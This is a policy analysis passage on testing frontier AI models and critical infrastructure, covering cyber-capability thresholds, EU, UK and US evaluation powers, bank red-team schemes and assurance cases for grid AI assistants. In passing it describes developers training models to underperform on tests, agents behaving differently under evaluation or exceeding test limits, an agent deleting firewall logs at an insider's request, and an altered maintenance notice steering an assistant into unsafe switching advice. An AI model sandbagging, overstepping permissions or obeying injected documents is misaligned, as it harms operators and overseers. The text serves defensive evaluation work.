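More attempts would make the result more predictable. If the threshold were 30 successes in 100 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20% would reach it only about 1% of the time. The result for a model with a true rate very close to 30% would remain unpredictable however many attempts the testers ran. The government could also publish a practice network of similar difficulty so that developers could estimate their result before submitting a model.

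A developer that knows the threshold may try to keep its model just below it. If the test tasks are secret, it could do this by making the model worse at attacking networks, which would serve the government's purpose. It could also train the model to underperform on what look like tests, or submit an early version and improve it later. Testers can look for signs of underperformance and retest the final version. Neither check is perfect, but both would still be needed if the threshold were secret, since a developer can submit an early version without knowing the threshold.

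Any threshold would also need regular revision. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9), so a threshold that only the best model crossed in August could cover most new models by the following summer. The agencies would then have to review far more models or raise the threshold. If the threshold were public, Congress could ask whether they had raised it because defences had improved or because they could not keep up with the reviews.

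The compromise therefore looks workable if the public rule describes a general ability and the agencies run enough attempts. It would reveal little to attackers. It would not help with developers that refuse to submit models, because compelling them would require legal power.

### Britain's agreements and the EU's legal power

Developers also give UK AISI access voluntarily, but the institute has published much more about its findings, including its range results. It had no legal power to require another test when a configuration problem stopped it from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

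Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. Its AI Office can use this power when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

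| Route | Basis for access | Timing | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led review (US) | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No penalty in the order |
| CAISI (US) | Agreements with five developers | Before and after public release | No known penalty |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Often before release | No legal penalty |
| European Commission | AI Act | Mainly after the model reaches the EU market | Fine |

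The Commission's power is the only one of these that a developer cannot decline, but it will often come too late to give operators advance notice, because the Act generally does not apply to the research and testing of models before a company puts them on the market. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks before release, but they do this themselves.

The power should matter most when a developer stops cooperating after release or a model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer claimed. It adds less for open-weight models, since any government can download the weights and test them without permission. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

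### What reaches infrastructure operators

Section 3 allows agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention operators. CISA helps run the process, so it can use what it learns in its warnings, but section 3 does not require it to.

The most direct benefit is early access as a trusted partner, which could let a power company use a new model to search its own software for flaws before attackers have the same tool. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and says the government has not published how it chose them. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without such criteria, a large bank with contacts in Washington is more likely to get access than a small water utility that might need the help more. The order also tells CISA to help local utilities and similar operators get access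 to covered models where appropriate.

Most operators could use a short unclassified notice that gives a model's expected release date, the kinds of weakness it exploits well and the defences that stopped it in testing. They do not need its exact score. With 30 days' notice, a water company could replace default passwords, disconnect an unused remote link and rehearse running the plant by hand, though it probably could not update its controllers. The Congressional Research Service also thinks that information from the order's clearinghouse could strengthen operators' defences if it is timely and specific enough to act on.

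The review process can also disrupt operators that use AI themselves. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, customers lost access without warning and had no published way to regain it. De Mooy names health systems and banks among the organisations exposed to this risk. A hospital or grid operator that had built a tool on one of those models would have needed a replacement, or enough trained staff to manage without the tool for 19 days.

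## Attack exercises against operators' live systems

Testers can attack an operator's live systems, with its permission, to find out whether its defences would hold. Advance notice of a new model helps the operator decide what to fix first, but it does not show this. Financial regulators have formalised these exercises as threat-led penetration testing. An ordinary penetration test looks for flaws, often in a single system, while a threat-led test imitates a particular kind of attacker targeting the whole organisation. It therefore also checks whether an employee might open a malicious email and whether the team responsible for detecting intruders would notice the attack.

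### An EU test from start to finish

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial companies to undergo these tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow the method of TIBER-EU, an existing European framework. A large bank would go through the test as follows.

A public authority notifies the bank that it must run a test. Within three months, the bank names someone to lead the test and submits a plan. Within six months of the notification, it submits the scope, which lists the essential functions that testers will attack, such as making payments. To choose these functions, the bank considers how much harm a failure would do to the financial system, whether another company could take over the function, and who else depends on it. The bank's management body and the authority must approve the scope.

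An outside intelligence company then writes the threat profile, which describes who is likely to attack the bank, how those attackers operate and where the bank is exposed. This usually takes about four weeks and produces proposed attack scenarios, from which the test leader selects at least three. For example, criminals might get in through a supplier to steal customer data, or a hostile state might try to stop payments. Each scenario has "flags", specific targets that the testers try to reach.

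The covert attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report on progress every week. If they can't get past an obstacle, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. A real attacker might spend a year getting past the same obstacle, and the leg-up lets the testers examine the defences behind it without waiting. A bank has done better if the testers had to ask for a leg-up.

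Attacking live systems can crash them or damage data, so the test leader can suspend the test. The rules forbid testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, making uncontrolled changes or touching systems outside the test's scope. Afterwards, the testers must remove their malware and securely delete any passwords they obtained.

Once the attack is over, the bank tells its defenders that it happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders then write their own. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two groups replay it together, comparing what the testers did with what the defenders saw. A defender may discover that the testers caused an alert she had dismissed. The groups also work on weaknesses that the test exposed and on anything the testers could not try.

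Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of leaving the weakness unfixed. The authority also issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, which helps authorities in other EU countries recognise the test. A bank can receive the attestation even if the testers reached every flag.

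A bank that uses all the time allowed would take about 60 weeks to complete these steps: 26 for the scope, 4 for intelligence, 12 for the attack, 10 for the review and 8 for the repair plan. This total excludes the authority's own checks and the repairs themselves.

### Who knows about the test

The bank's defenders, known as the blue team, do not know that a test is under way. According to the Commission, staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. The only people who know about the test are the management body, the testers, the intelligence company, the authority and a small "control team" inside the bank.

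The control team needs senior members because it may have to restrain defenders who mistake the test for a real attack. For example, if a defender spots the testers and wants to disconnect the payment system, the control team learns of the detection and can limit the response before it harms customers, preferably without revealing the test.

The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* requires testers to have permission to test the systems in scope so that they do not break Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The guide also lets the company being tested halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system.

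If the defenders catch the testers and the test cannot otherwise continue, the EU rules allow a limited joint exercise. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the testers resume their attack after being detected. The defenders then know what to look for, so any later detection is weaker evidence of how they would normally perform.

### Three public schemes

Britain's scheme, CBEST, has run since 2014 and has much the same stages as the EU tests. The Bank of England, including its Prudential Regulation Authority, operates it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A project takes 9 to 12 months on average, including roughly 14 weeks of testing. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can ask for a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and companies can also volunteer.

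CISA's red team works in any infrastructure sector, but it tests private operators only when they invite it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team assessment as simulating real attacks to measure how well an organisation detects and responds to them. In another assessment, CISA measured how long an intruder could remain on the network, then worked with the defenders on the weaknesses it had found.

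The EU tests have the firmest timetable. They take place every three years, according to *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a guide to the rules by the company BAUER GROUP.

| | CISA red team | CBEST | EU threat-led tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Infrastructure operators that ask | Financial companies that regulators select, plus volunteers | Major banks, exchanges, insurers, payment companies and others, unless the authority exempts them |
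| Frequency | On request | No fixed interval | Every three years |
| Who pays for the testers | Mainly CISA, since its own staff do the work | The company | The company |
| Who chooses the testers | CISA | The company, from accredited firms | The company, unless the authority objects |
| What happens to the results | The operator gets a detailed report; CISA publishes some lessons | The regulator supervises repairs and publishes combined findings | The authority receives a summary and repair plan, then issues an attestation |

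A tester whom the company picks and pays has a commercial reason to please it. The Bank of England's guide acknowledges that a company might leave vulnerable systems out of the scope, warn its security team or press the testers for a more favourable report. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect any of this, but they could lose a client by doing so. The regulator's role in setting the scope is probably a better safeguard. In CBEST, the regulator identifies the business services to test, and the company then proposes the systems that support them.

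The Bank also wants companies to change testers between assessments and says it will scrutinise those that do not. Under DORA, banks that EU supervisors class as "significant", including the largest, may use only outside testers. Other financial companies may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. The intelligence must always come from an outside company.

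The schemes also differ in how closely they tie testing to supervision. In CBEST, supervisors sit on the regulator's team and use the results to judge the company's security. The EU rules encourage authorities not to let the officials who manage a bank's test supervise that bank during the test, so that the bank treats it as a chance to learn. This should reduce the temptation to arrange an easy test, but only partly, because supervisors still see the findings afterwards.

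CISA avoids the payment problem, but its results may give too favourable a picture of a sector, because operators that ask for a red team probably care more about security than those that do not. It also has far fewer testers than there are operators, and it can only advise a private company to fix the weaknesses it finds.

### Two CISA tests with different outcomes

CISA ran the two assessments behind its August 2026 advisory at the same time and with nearly identical methods. "Organization A" was in the government services and facilities sector. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) identifies "Organization B" as a water and wastewater utility. CISA tested both organisations' office networks and cloud accounts, and also tried to reach the utility's control network.

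Security software raised alerts at both organisations. Staff at A did not respond effectively, and CISA's team carried on unnoticed. Staff at B took about 2, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate the three computers the team had reached, which ended the intrusion, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

The test at B then continued with major help from the utility's own IT staff, who gave CISA's team a position inside the network. This arrangement is called an "assumed breach". From there the team took full control of the system that manages logins and gained access to every employee's email, but the defenders blocked its attempt to enter the control network.

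*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how real alerts at organization A got lost among thousands of false alarms, many of which were rated more serious. At one point, security staff examined alerts that the red team had caused, could not work out who owned the system, and marked the alerts as false. A had several security teams with different tools, and none could see what the others saw. It had no written procedure for escalating a problem, so analysts who were unsure tended to wait.

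Staff at B knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act. WaterISAC stresses that the utility's success was not due to a bigger budget, which is encouraging for small water companies. Still, these were only two organisations, and they differed in more than their habits. A had several security teams, which suggests a more complicated organisation, where it may be harder to learn what is normal.

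The title of Paganini's article is accurate but makes the two results sound more alike than they were. An attacker who relied on those three computers would have failed at B, but one who already had a working login might have succeeded, because the utility stored some passwords in plain text and had given some accounts too many privileges. A single verdict on B would have left out either its quick response or its weak internal controls.

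Most of the defensive lessons are inexpensive. CISA wants organisations to tune their alerts so that unusual activity stands out, and to give security staff "clear authority unhindered by bureaucracy". Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) adds that organisations should look for unused or excessive permissions, and set up and regularly review procedures for detecting and handling cloud break-ins. Neither of the organisations tested had set conditions for logins by accounts that software uses. This gap matters more as operators install AI agents with their own accounts.

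The weaknesses CISA found were in settings, passwords and permissions, not previously unknown software flaws. An operator can check these without a red team. It makes sense to do those checks first, because a few months of expert attack is an expensive way to find problems such as a readable password. The checks cannot show whether someone will act on the right alert when many others are waiting.

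### What the latest CBEST tests found

Testers found similar weaknesses in banks, even though banks have larger security budgets than most water utilities. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* combines the findings of 13 assessments. Testers succeeded because of unpatched software, weak passwords, excessive access rights and poorly tuned monitoring. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. At some companies, an intruder in the software development systems could reach the live systems because the two were not properly separated.

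Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling, which could allow an attacker with stolen details to get further access. The most common scenarios in the tests involved a compromised supplier, deception of staff or a malicious insider.

The Bank counts 469 successful "tactics" across the assessments, an average of 36 per company. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. A long test with persistent testers will produce more successes than a short one, even against equally good defences.

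Companies also scored their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence, and on the whole they exceeded the target in every area. Those scores may well have been accurate, since a company can know a lot about its attackers and still store passwords badly. But a regulator relying on self-assessment would have had little warning of the basic problems the testers found.

The Bank warns that quick fixes often leave the cause in place. If testers find a readable password, for example, deleting it closes that route, but staff will write down another unless they have somewhere safe to keep it. The Bank therefore wants companies to check that repairs work and that they reduce the risk, with oversight from risk managers and internal auditors. Repeating the part of the attack that succeeded would test a repair directly.

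### How an AI-enabled attacker changes the test

The weaknesses that CISA and the Bank found are largely the ones that attackers exploit with ARTEX, so existing tests cover much of what an AI-enabled attacker would try. They reproduce the speed of such an attacker less well. In a joint statement published by the FCA in May 2026, the UK's financial authorities said that current frontier models exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. In a threat-led test, by contrast, testers usually imitate a patient intruder who has at least 12 weeks and tries to avoid detection.

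Fast, simultaneous intrusions can overwhelm a team that handles single intrusions well. Suppose a company has two analysts on duty, and each needs 10 minutes to examine and isolate a computer. If an attacker compromises three computers, the analysts finish within 20 minutes. If AI agents compromise 30 at once, the last computer stays connected for 150 minutes. The fastest ARTEX intrusions gained administrator-level access in under three hours, so the analysts would have little time left even if they made no mistakes.

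A test for this threat should therefore include a burst of activity across many systems, preferably at night or during another incident. Testers should record how long the last computer stayed connected rather than the average, which would look much better. They should also check whether automated defences can isolate machines without waiting for a person and without shutting down something essential by mistake.

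Deception needs a different kind of test. The NCSC notes in the Bank's review that AI has made phishing easier and that staff may find malicious messages harder to recognise. If the company has agreed in advance, testers could send each employee a different message based on public information about their work, or call the help desk with an imitated voice. Such a test is useful if it shows whether the company's procedures protect it when the deception is convincing. For example, a help desk that always calls back on a known number does not depend on staff recognising a fake voice.

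The threat profile can become outdated during a long project. CBEST allows about 10 weeks for intelligence and 14 for testing, so information from the first week may be 24 weeks old when testing ends. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than double in that time. Both schemes keep the intelligence company available during the attack, so the scenarios could be updated if an important model appeared halfway through.

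No published rule in the three schemes yet requires a test against an AI-enabled attacker, but the British scheme is moving in that direction. UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications for financial stability*, a summary by the banking industry's trade body, reports that the Bank is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a related scheme for a wider range of companies. The scenarios would emphasize disruption at many companies at once and shorter response times. The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury already expect companies to be able to detect and contain faster attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). A bank could pass a conventional test without showing that it can do this.

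The EU rules allow AI scenarios. One of the selected scenarios may involve a threat that does not exist yet. The others must be based on threat intelligence, but an attacker using ARTEX would now qualify because there is plenty of evidence of real attacks. The rules also allow "pooled" tests, in which several financial companies that share a technology supplier take part together and at least one scenario targets the supplier's systems. These tests come closest to the simultaneous disruption that worries the Bank of England, and they would be more informative if all the companies had to respond on the same day.

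Accounts of CISA's August advisory describe no AI-enabled adversary in the two tests.

### Whether testers may use AI agents

Human testers can imitate some of what an AI-enabled attacker does without using an AI agent. To test how quickly defenders respond, they could place harmless files on 30 computers to trigger the same alerts as an attack. But they would have to run an agent to find out whether it would discover a new route through the network.

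The articles of the EU regulation neither permit nor forbid using an AI agent in these tests. They require an external testing team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. CBEST accreditation likewise requires companies to employ certified individuals. Those people could presumably use an agent as a tool and would remain responsible for it. The EU bans on uncontrolled changes and out-of-scope systems would still apply, and the July incident at UK AISI showed that an agent may exceed such limits.

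An operator that allows AI agents on a live network would be wise to enforce the test's scope with network controls. It could let an agent search for weaknesses and propose the next step, but require a person to approve any action that would change a system. Approval makes the test safer but slower, so it would no longer show how defenders cope with an attack at machine speed. Testers could run the agent without approvals on a copy of the network and use harmless alerts to test the defenders on the real one.

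An AI agent that runs on its developer's computers may also send the developer details of the operator's weaknesses. The EU rules already require the control team to assess the risk of giving outside testers sensitive information, and the same assessment should cover the company that supplies the model. Running an open-weight model on the operator's own machines would avoid the transfer, but such a model may be less capable.

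### Testing operational technology safely

The Commission's rules allow some risk of a crash because a bank's staff can usually contain it. In a water plant, a crash or a mistaken command could interrupt treatment or cause physical harm. Testers therefore usually attack the live office network, stop where it connects to the plant's systems, and test the rest with a safer method.

The live part can still provide strong evidence. In an assessment published in November 2024, CISA (2024) gained control of an operator's login server and a human-machine interface, the screen from which staff watch and control plant equipment. By reaching that screen, testers show that the route exists without having to change a setting.

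Testers can build a replica to learn what an intruder could do next. For a water plant, this might be a spare controller of the same model, running the same software and connected to a simulated tank and pump. The testers can command it to overdose the water with chlorine, see whether an independent safety device intervenes, then reset everything and try again. They can also let an AI agent attack the replica if they have isolated it properly.

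A replica shows how the plant should work according to its records. The real plant may contain a replacement part with older software, a remote link that a contractor forgot to remove, or a safety limit that an engineer relaxed years ago. Comparing the replica with a recent backup of the live controllers will reveal some of these differences, but not physical faults such as a sticking valve.

During a planned outage, testers can work on the actual equipment while it is not serving customers, and check whether a particular controller rejects an unauthorised command or a particular valve closes. However, outages are short and infrequent, and maintenance crews need the same hours. Everyone also knows that the test is happening, so it shows little about how well the operator would detect a real attack. At a water plant with no water flowing, testers cannot see how quickly a wrong chemical dose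 would spread. They must also undo every change before the plant restarts, because a forgotten test setting could cause the same harm as an attack.

In a table-top exercise, staff talk through an attack as a leader adds new information, without using any equipment. For instance, the leader might say that the control screen shows a normal chlorine level but a laboratory sample shows far too much. Staff then have to work out who can order a shutdown, how long the plant can run by hand, and whom to call if the phones depend on the same network. Discussing these questions would expose the confusion about authority that hampered Organization A, at almost no risk to the plant. But people in a meeting tend to assume that the backup pump will start and that the one engineer who understands it will answer the phone. Having the night shift run part of the plant by hand for an hour would test some of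 those assumptions.

An operator can combine these methods, but it has to check for gaps between them. Suppose testers stop at the edge of the control network, then begin the replica test with access to a controller. Neither exercise tests whether an intruder could get from the edge of the network to the controller. The operator could test that during the next outage, with the equipment stopped and the security team watching for an alert.

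## Testing AI products used to run infrastructure

Keeping intruders away from a plant's controls does not protect the plant from bad advice by an AI product that the operator installed itself. Someone buying such a product needs answers to four questions:

- Can an attacker manipulate it?
- Does it leak data?
- Does it fail in unusual conditions?
- Can staff override it in time?

An AI product can be secure but unreliable. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand on a computer with no outside connection has few ways to leak data. But if its training data cover only mild winters, its forecasts may be badly wrong in a severe frost.

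Data can leak from the model as well as from the files around it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model trained on plant readings may retain them longer than the plant would. Pressure and flow readings can reveal how a site operates, and network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years.

Testing an AI product's software alone does not show whether staff can override it in time. They must be able to notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm arrives. Suppose a product doses water with too much chlorine, and the water takes 40 minutes to reach the first customer. If the alarm sounds after 10 minutes, and staff take 15 minutes to find the cause and 5 to close the valve, they have 10 minutes to spare. If the only person on duty at night needs another 20 minutes to reach the control room, the response takes 50 minutes, which is too late.

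### The Energy Department's testbeds

In April 2026 the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. The testbed is meant for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, AI suppliers, national laboratories, research institutions and other qualified organisations, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

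Users upload a model and run adversarial tests, which try to manipulate its behaviour or extract private information from it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. They are relevant to the first three of the buyer's questions but don't show whether staff can override the product.

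The department has not named the attacks that Mjölnir runs. A common adversarial test makes small changes to a model's input. To test a demand forecast, for example, a tester might alter temperature readings by less than the sensors' normal error and see how much the forecast changes.

Users can compare models to see which is most robust and by what margin. The margin can matter more than the ranking. If the altered temperatures shift model A's forecast by 100 megawatts and model B's by 600, a grid operator with 500 megawatts of generation in reserve could cover A's error but not B's. A third model whose forecast shifted by only 50 megawatts would rank above A, but the operator would gain little by choosing it.

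The department gave no test results at the launch and appears to have published none since. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes the testbed's purpose but reports no findings. The department could publish the types of attack and their average success rates without naming products. Until it does, a utility can't judge how demanding the tests are, so a vendor's statement that it tested a product on Mjölnir means little.

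Mjölnir suits a vendor that has its own model. A vendor whose product runs on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic has no copy to upload, and the model is only part of what it sells. In July, CESER and Livermore announced Stormbreaker, an extension for large language models and agents. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that the performance of these systems also depends on their instructions, prompts, tools and surroundings. An ordinary benchmark varies only the model, because it gives different models the same fixed set of tasks.

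Stormbreaker offers two methods. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more components, such as the instructions or a tool, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a task progressively harder until the model fails. A utility could use the first method to see whether an assistant becomes less reliable when it is given a new tool, and the second to see how many contradictory documents the assistant can handle.

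Other laboratories do similar work. NLR, an Energy Department laboratory, attacks AI models in a cyber range as part of a project on detecting attacks against groups of small energy sources. Idaho National Laboratory and industry partners run AMARANTH, a project on the safety and resilience of AI for the grid.

The department also promotes the kind of product it helps to test. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission, a research programme, funds AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time. There is no sign that this has made any test result more lenient, but it is another reason to publish the test methods so that outsiders can check them.

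### Guidance on AI in operational technology

A testbed cannot reproduce every plant, so operators also have to test a product where they will use it. In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies issued guidance with four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. Under the guidance, operators should first check whether an established technology would meet their needs.

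The operator then tests the product in stages, starting on test equipment, where a rough simulation allows quick changes. It moves on to a more realistic system that may include real controllers but does not serve customers. The operator should try the product in the working plant only after enough of this testing.

The guidance also asks operators to compare a product's false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps, of which 10 are about to fail. It catches 90% of the failing pumps and wrongly flags 3% of the healthy ones. Staff would receive about 39 alarms, 9 real and 30 false. More than three-quarters of the alarms would waste a maintenance crew's time, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise both percentages.

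Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, so an operator may acquire AI without having set out to buy it. The agencies therefore recommend contracts that require vendors to:

- disclose which AI features a product contains and where its models run
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- let the operator switch AI features off under agreed conditions

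They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI product, because a permanent connection into the plant gives attackers another way in. If the product's results fall below a set threshold, the plant should return to ordinary automation or manual control.

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly concern office IT and that AI products may not meet the safety standards that plants require. An operator that follows the guidance must therefore set many of its own criteria for passing a test, which is easier for a large utility than for a small one.

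### Later guidance on agents

In May 2026 six agencies from five countries published advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Under that advice, an agent could sort maintenance requests but could not open circuit breakers.

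In one of its examples, a company gives an agent permission to change files across its computers so that it can install security updates. An insider asks the agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. This agent would pass a test that checked only whether updates were installed. A better test would include requests the agent should refuse and check whether its permissions would block the action if it agreed.

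The agencies recommend testing agents throughout development, with different tools, levels of autonomy and environments. But they say current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. They call reliable validation "nearly impossible" with these gaps. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation than in normal use.

These statements are compatible if tests are mainly for finding faults. An operator can fix or reject an agent that fails a test, but should not treat a pass as proof that the agent is safe. The operator has to rely more on limits that hold even when the agent misbehaves, such as narrow permissions and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. In separate advice on using agents for cyber defence, the Directorate says autonomy should grow only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's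 *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

### Whether AI needs its own kind of testing

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), CISA officials Spring and Bawa argued that organisations should not create a separate system for testing AI. They treat AI red-teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of the methods engineers have used to test software for more than four decades.

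They argue that supposedly new problems with AI are familiar from other software. Software flaws can kill people, as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did in the 1980s. Car makers already have to show that automatic brakes cope with slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians. Ordinary programs can also behave unpredictably. In 2021 the web server NGINX had a flaw that could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of input.

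The comparison between AI and conventional software is strong for safety and reliability but weaker for unpredictability. Most programs give the same output each time they receive the same input in the same state, although Spring and Bawa call software "fundamentally probabilistic". When engineers find a faulty line of code, they can usually correct it and check the repair. A language model has no such line to correct, and training it to fix one answer may change others.

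Later guidance kept much of Spring and Bawa's approach. The 2025 guidance tells operators to assess AI within their existing risk processes, and the 2026 guidance on agents says AI security should not be a standalone discipline. A water company, for example, then doesn't need separate teams to approve software and AI. But the 2026 guidance also asks for new evaluation methods, and Stormbreaker exists because fixed benchmarks miss much of what affects an agent's behaviour. Spring and Bawa expected AI to need new tools and benchmarks, but agents have probably made that work larger than it looked in 2024.

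### An assurance case for a grid assistant

An operator will have many separate results from these tests and needs a way to judge whether they together support a claim about the system. An assurance case is a written argument that connects such a claim to the evidence for it and states the conditions under which the claim no longer holds.

The following example is based on the electricity-grid assistant described by Thapa and colleagues, with some details invented. To isolate a power line for repair, staff first open a circuit breaker, which can safely interrupt a heavy current, and then a disconnector, a simpler switch that generally cannot. An attacker alters a supplier's maintenance notice to reverse the order. When a staff member asks how to isolate the line, the assistant repeats the altered instruction. Opening the disconnector first could create an electric arc that damages equipment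 and injures a worker.

An accuracy test that compared the assistant's answer with the notice would mark the answer correct. The operator therefore has to test the assistant together with its documents, the people who use it and any other safeguards. It might make this claim:

*One altered document will not cause an unsafe switching action, provided that staff use the assistant as the operator's procedure describes.*

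The argument is that several barriers stand between the document and the switch:

| Argument | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered documents rarely reach the assistant | Testers try to insert false notices through every document source | A new source, or a change in how the operator verifies documents |
| The assistant usually flags instructions that conflict with the operator's procedures | Testers give it hundreds of altered notices and count the unsafe answers | An update to the model, its instructions or its search tool |
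| A separate program without AI blocks unsafe switching sequences | Testers enter known unsafe sequences for each part of the grid | A change to the grid or the safety rules, or a link to the assistant's documents |
| Staff reject unsafe advice that gets through | Drills with bad advice, including at night and under time pressure | Fewer staff, a new procedure, or permission for the assistant to operate switches |

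The barriers must also be independent. Suppose a false notice has a 10% chance of reaching the assistant, which always repeats it. Suppose also that the checking program misses the unsafe step 5% of the time, and that staff then accept it 20% of the time. The chance of an unsafe action is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%, for each false notice. If the checking program takes its rules from the same altered notice, it will miss the step every time, and the chance rises twentyfold to 0.10 × 1 × 0.20, or 2%.

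Staff may trust a recommendation more because a checking program has already approved it, so drills should include unsafe advice that the program appears to have approved.

Tests of the assistant alone provide the weakest support. Even if it handled hundreds of altered notices safely, the result would apply only to notices like those in the test, and an attacker can keep rewriting a notice until it works. The 0.1% estimate therefore assumes the assistant will not spot any false notices.

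Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the harm it can do. In this case, the most important limit is that the assistant cannot operate a switch. Their assurance criteria also include whether people can understand a system's output and respond to an incident. If the assistant shows which document each instruction came from, staff who spot an error can withdraw the notice before a colleague relies on it.

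The vendor can supply evidence about the model, but only the operator can test its own staff and its document sources. Someone independent of both should check the case, especially for a route it omits or two barriers that share a weakness.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

In the United States, an operator can generally choose whether to prepare such a case. The EU's AI Act will require comparable evidence for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act lists six infrastructure uses where AI is intended as a safety component: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

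AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a machine, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Systems for the listed infrastructure uses are exempt if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), a system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems that only provide information, improve efficiency or handle cybersecurity do not qualify. AI that closes a valve when pressure becomes dangerous would probably be high-risk. The grid assistant probably would not be, because it only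 advises staff, even though its advice could lead to an injury. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must test it against measures and thresholds it set in advance. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose and must resist attacks such as corrupted training data and manipulated inputs. People must be able to override or stop it. These duties cover most of the buyer's four questions. The Act does not set a pass mark for each product, so a vendor could choose a lenient threshold unless a technical standard specifies a stricter one.

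For the listed infrastructure uses, the vendor also assesses its own compliance. Regulators can inspect its records, but self-assessment alone does not provide the independent check that assurance requires.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed infrastructure uses, according to National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is a reasonable aim, given how few AI standards fit operational technology.

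The delay could still have a lasting effect because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin generally fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. OT components last so long that a plant could install an AI safety component in 2027 and run it until about 2040 without the vendor ever meeting the new requirements. The rule may also discourage vendors from improving old products. Operators can avoid some of these effects by writing the Act's testing requirements into contracts now.

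### Certifying once or testing after each change

A single certificate works best for a product that rarely changes. If a controller contains a small, fixed model and the equipment around it stays the same, the results of a thorough test may remain valid for years. The certificate is cheap to maintain, and many operators can rely on it.

Few language-model products are that stable. UK AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, were soon out of date. Even an unchanged product can become less reliable if conditions at the plant change.

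Repeating every test after every change would be impractical. If a full set of tests and staff drills takes six weeks and the vendor updates the product monthly, the operator will never catch up and may put off installing security fixes. More realistically, the operator could repeat only the tests that the change affects, which an assurance case helps to identify. After a model update, it could run the altered notices again overnight. After adding a document source, it would check whether testers could insert a false notice there.

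Operators, or a laboratory acting for several of them, should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly to stop vendors from tuning their products to these repeated tests.

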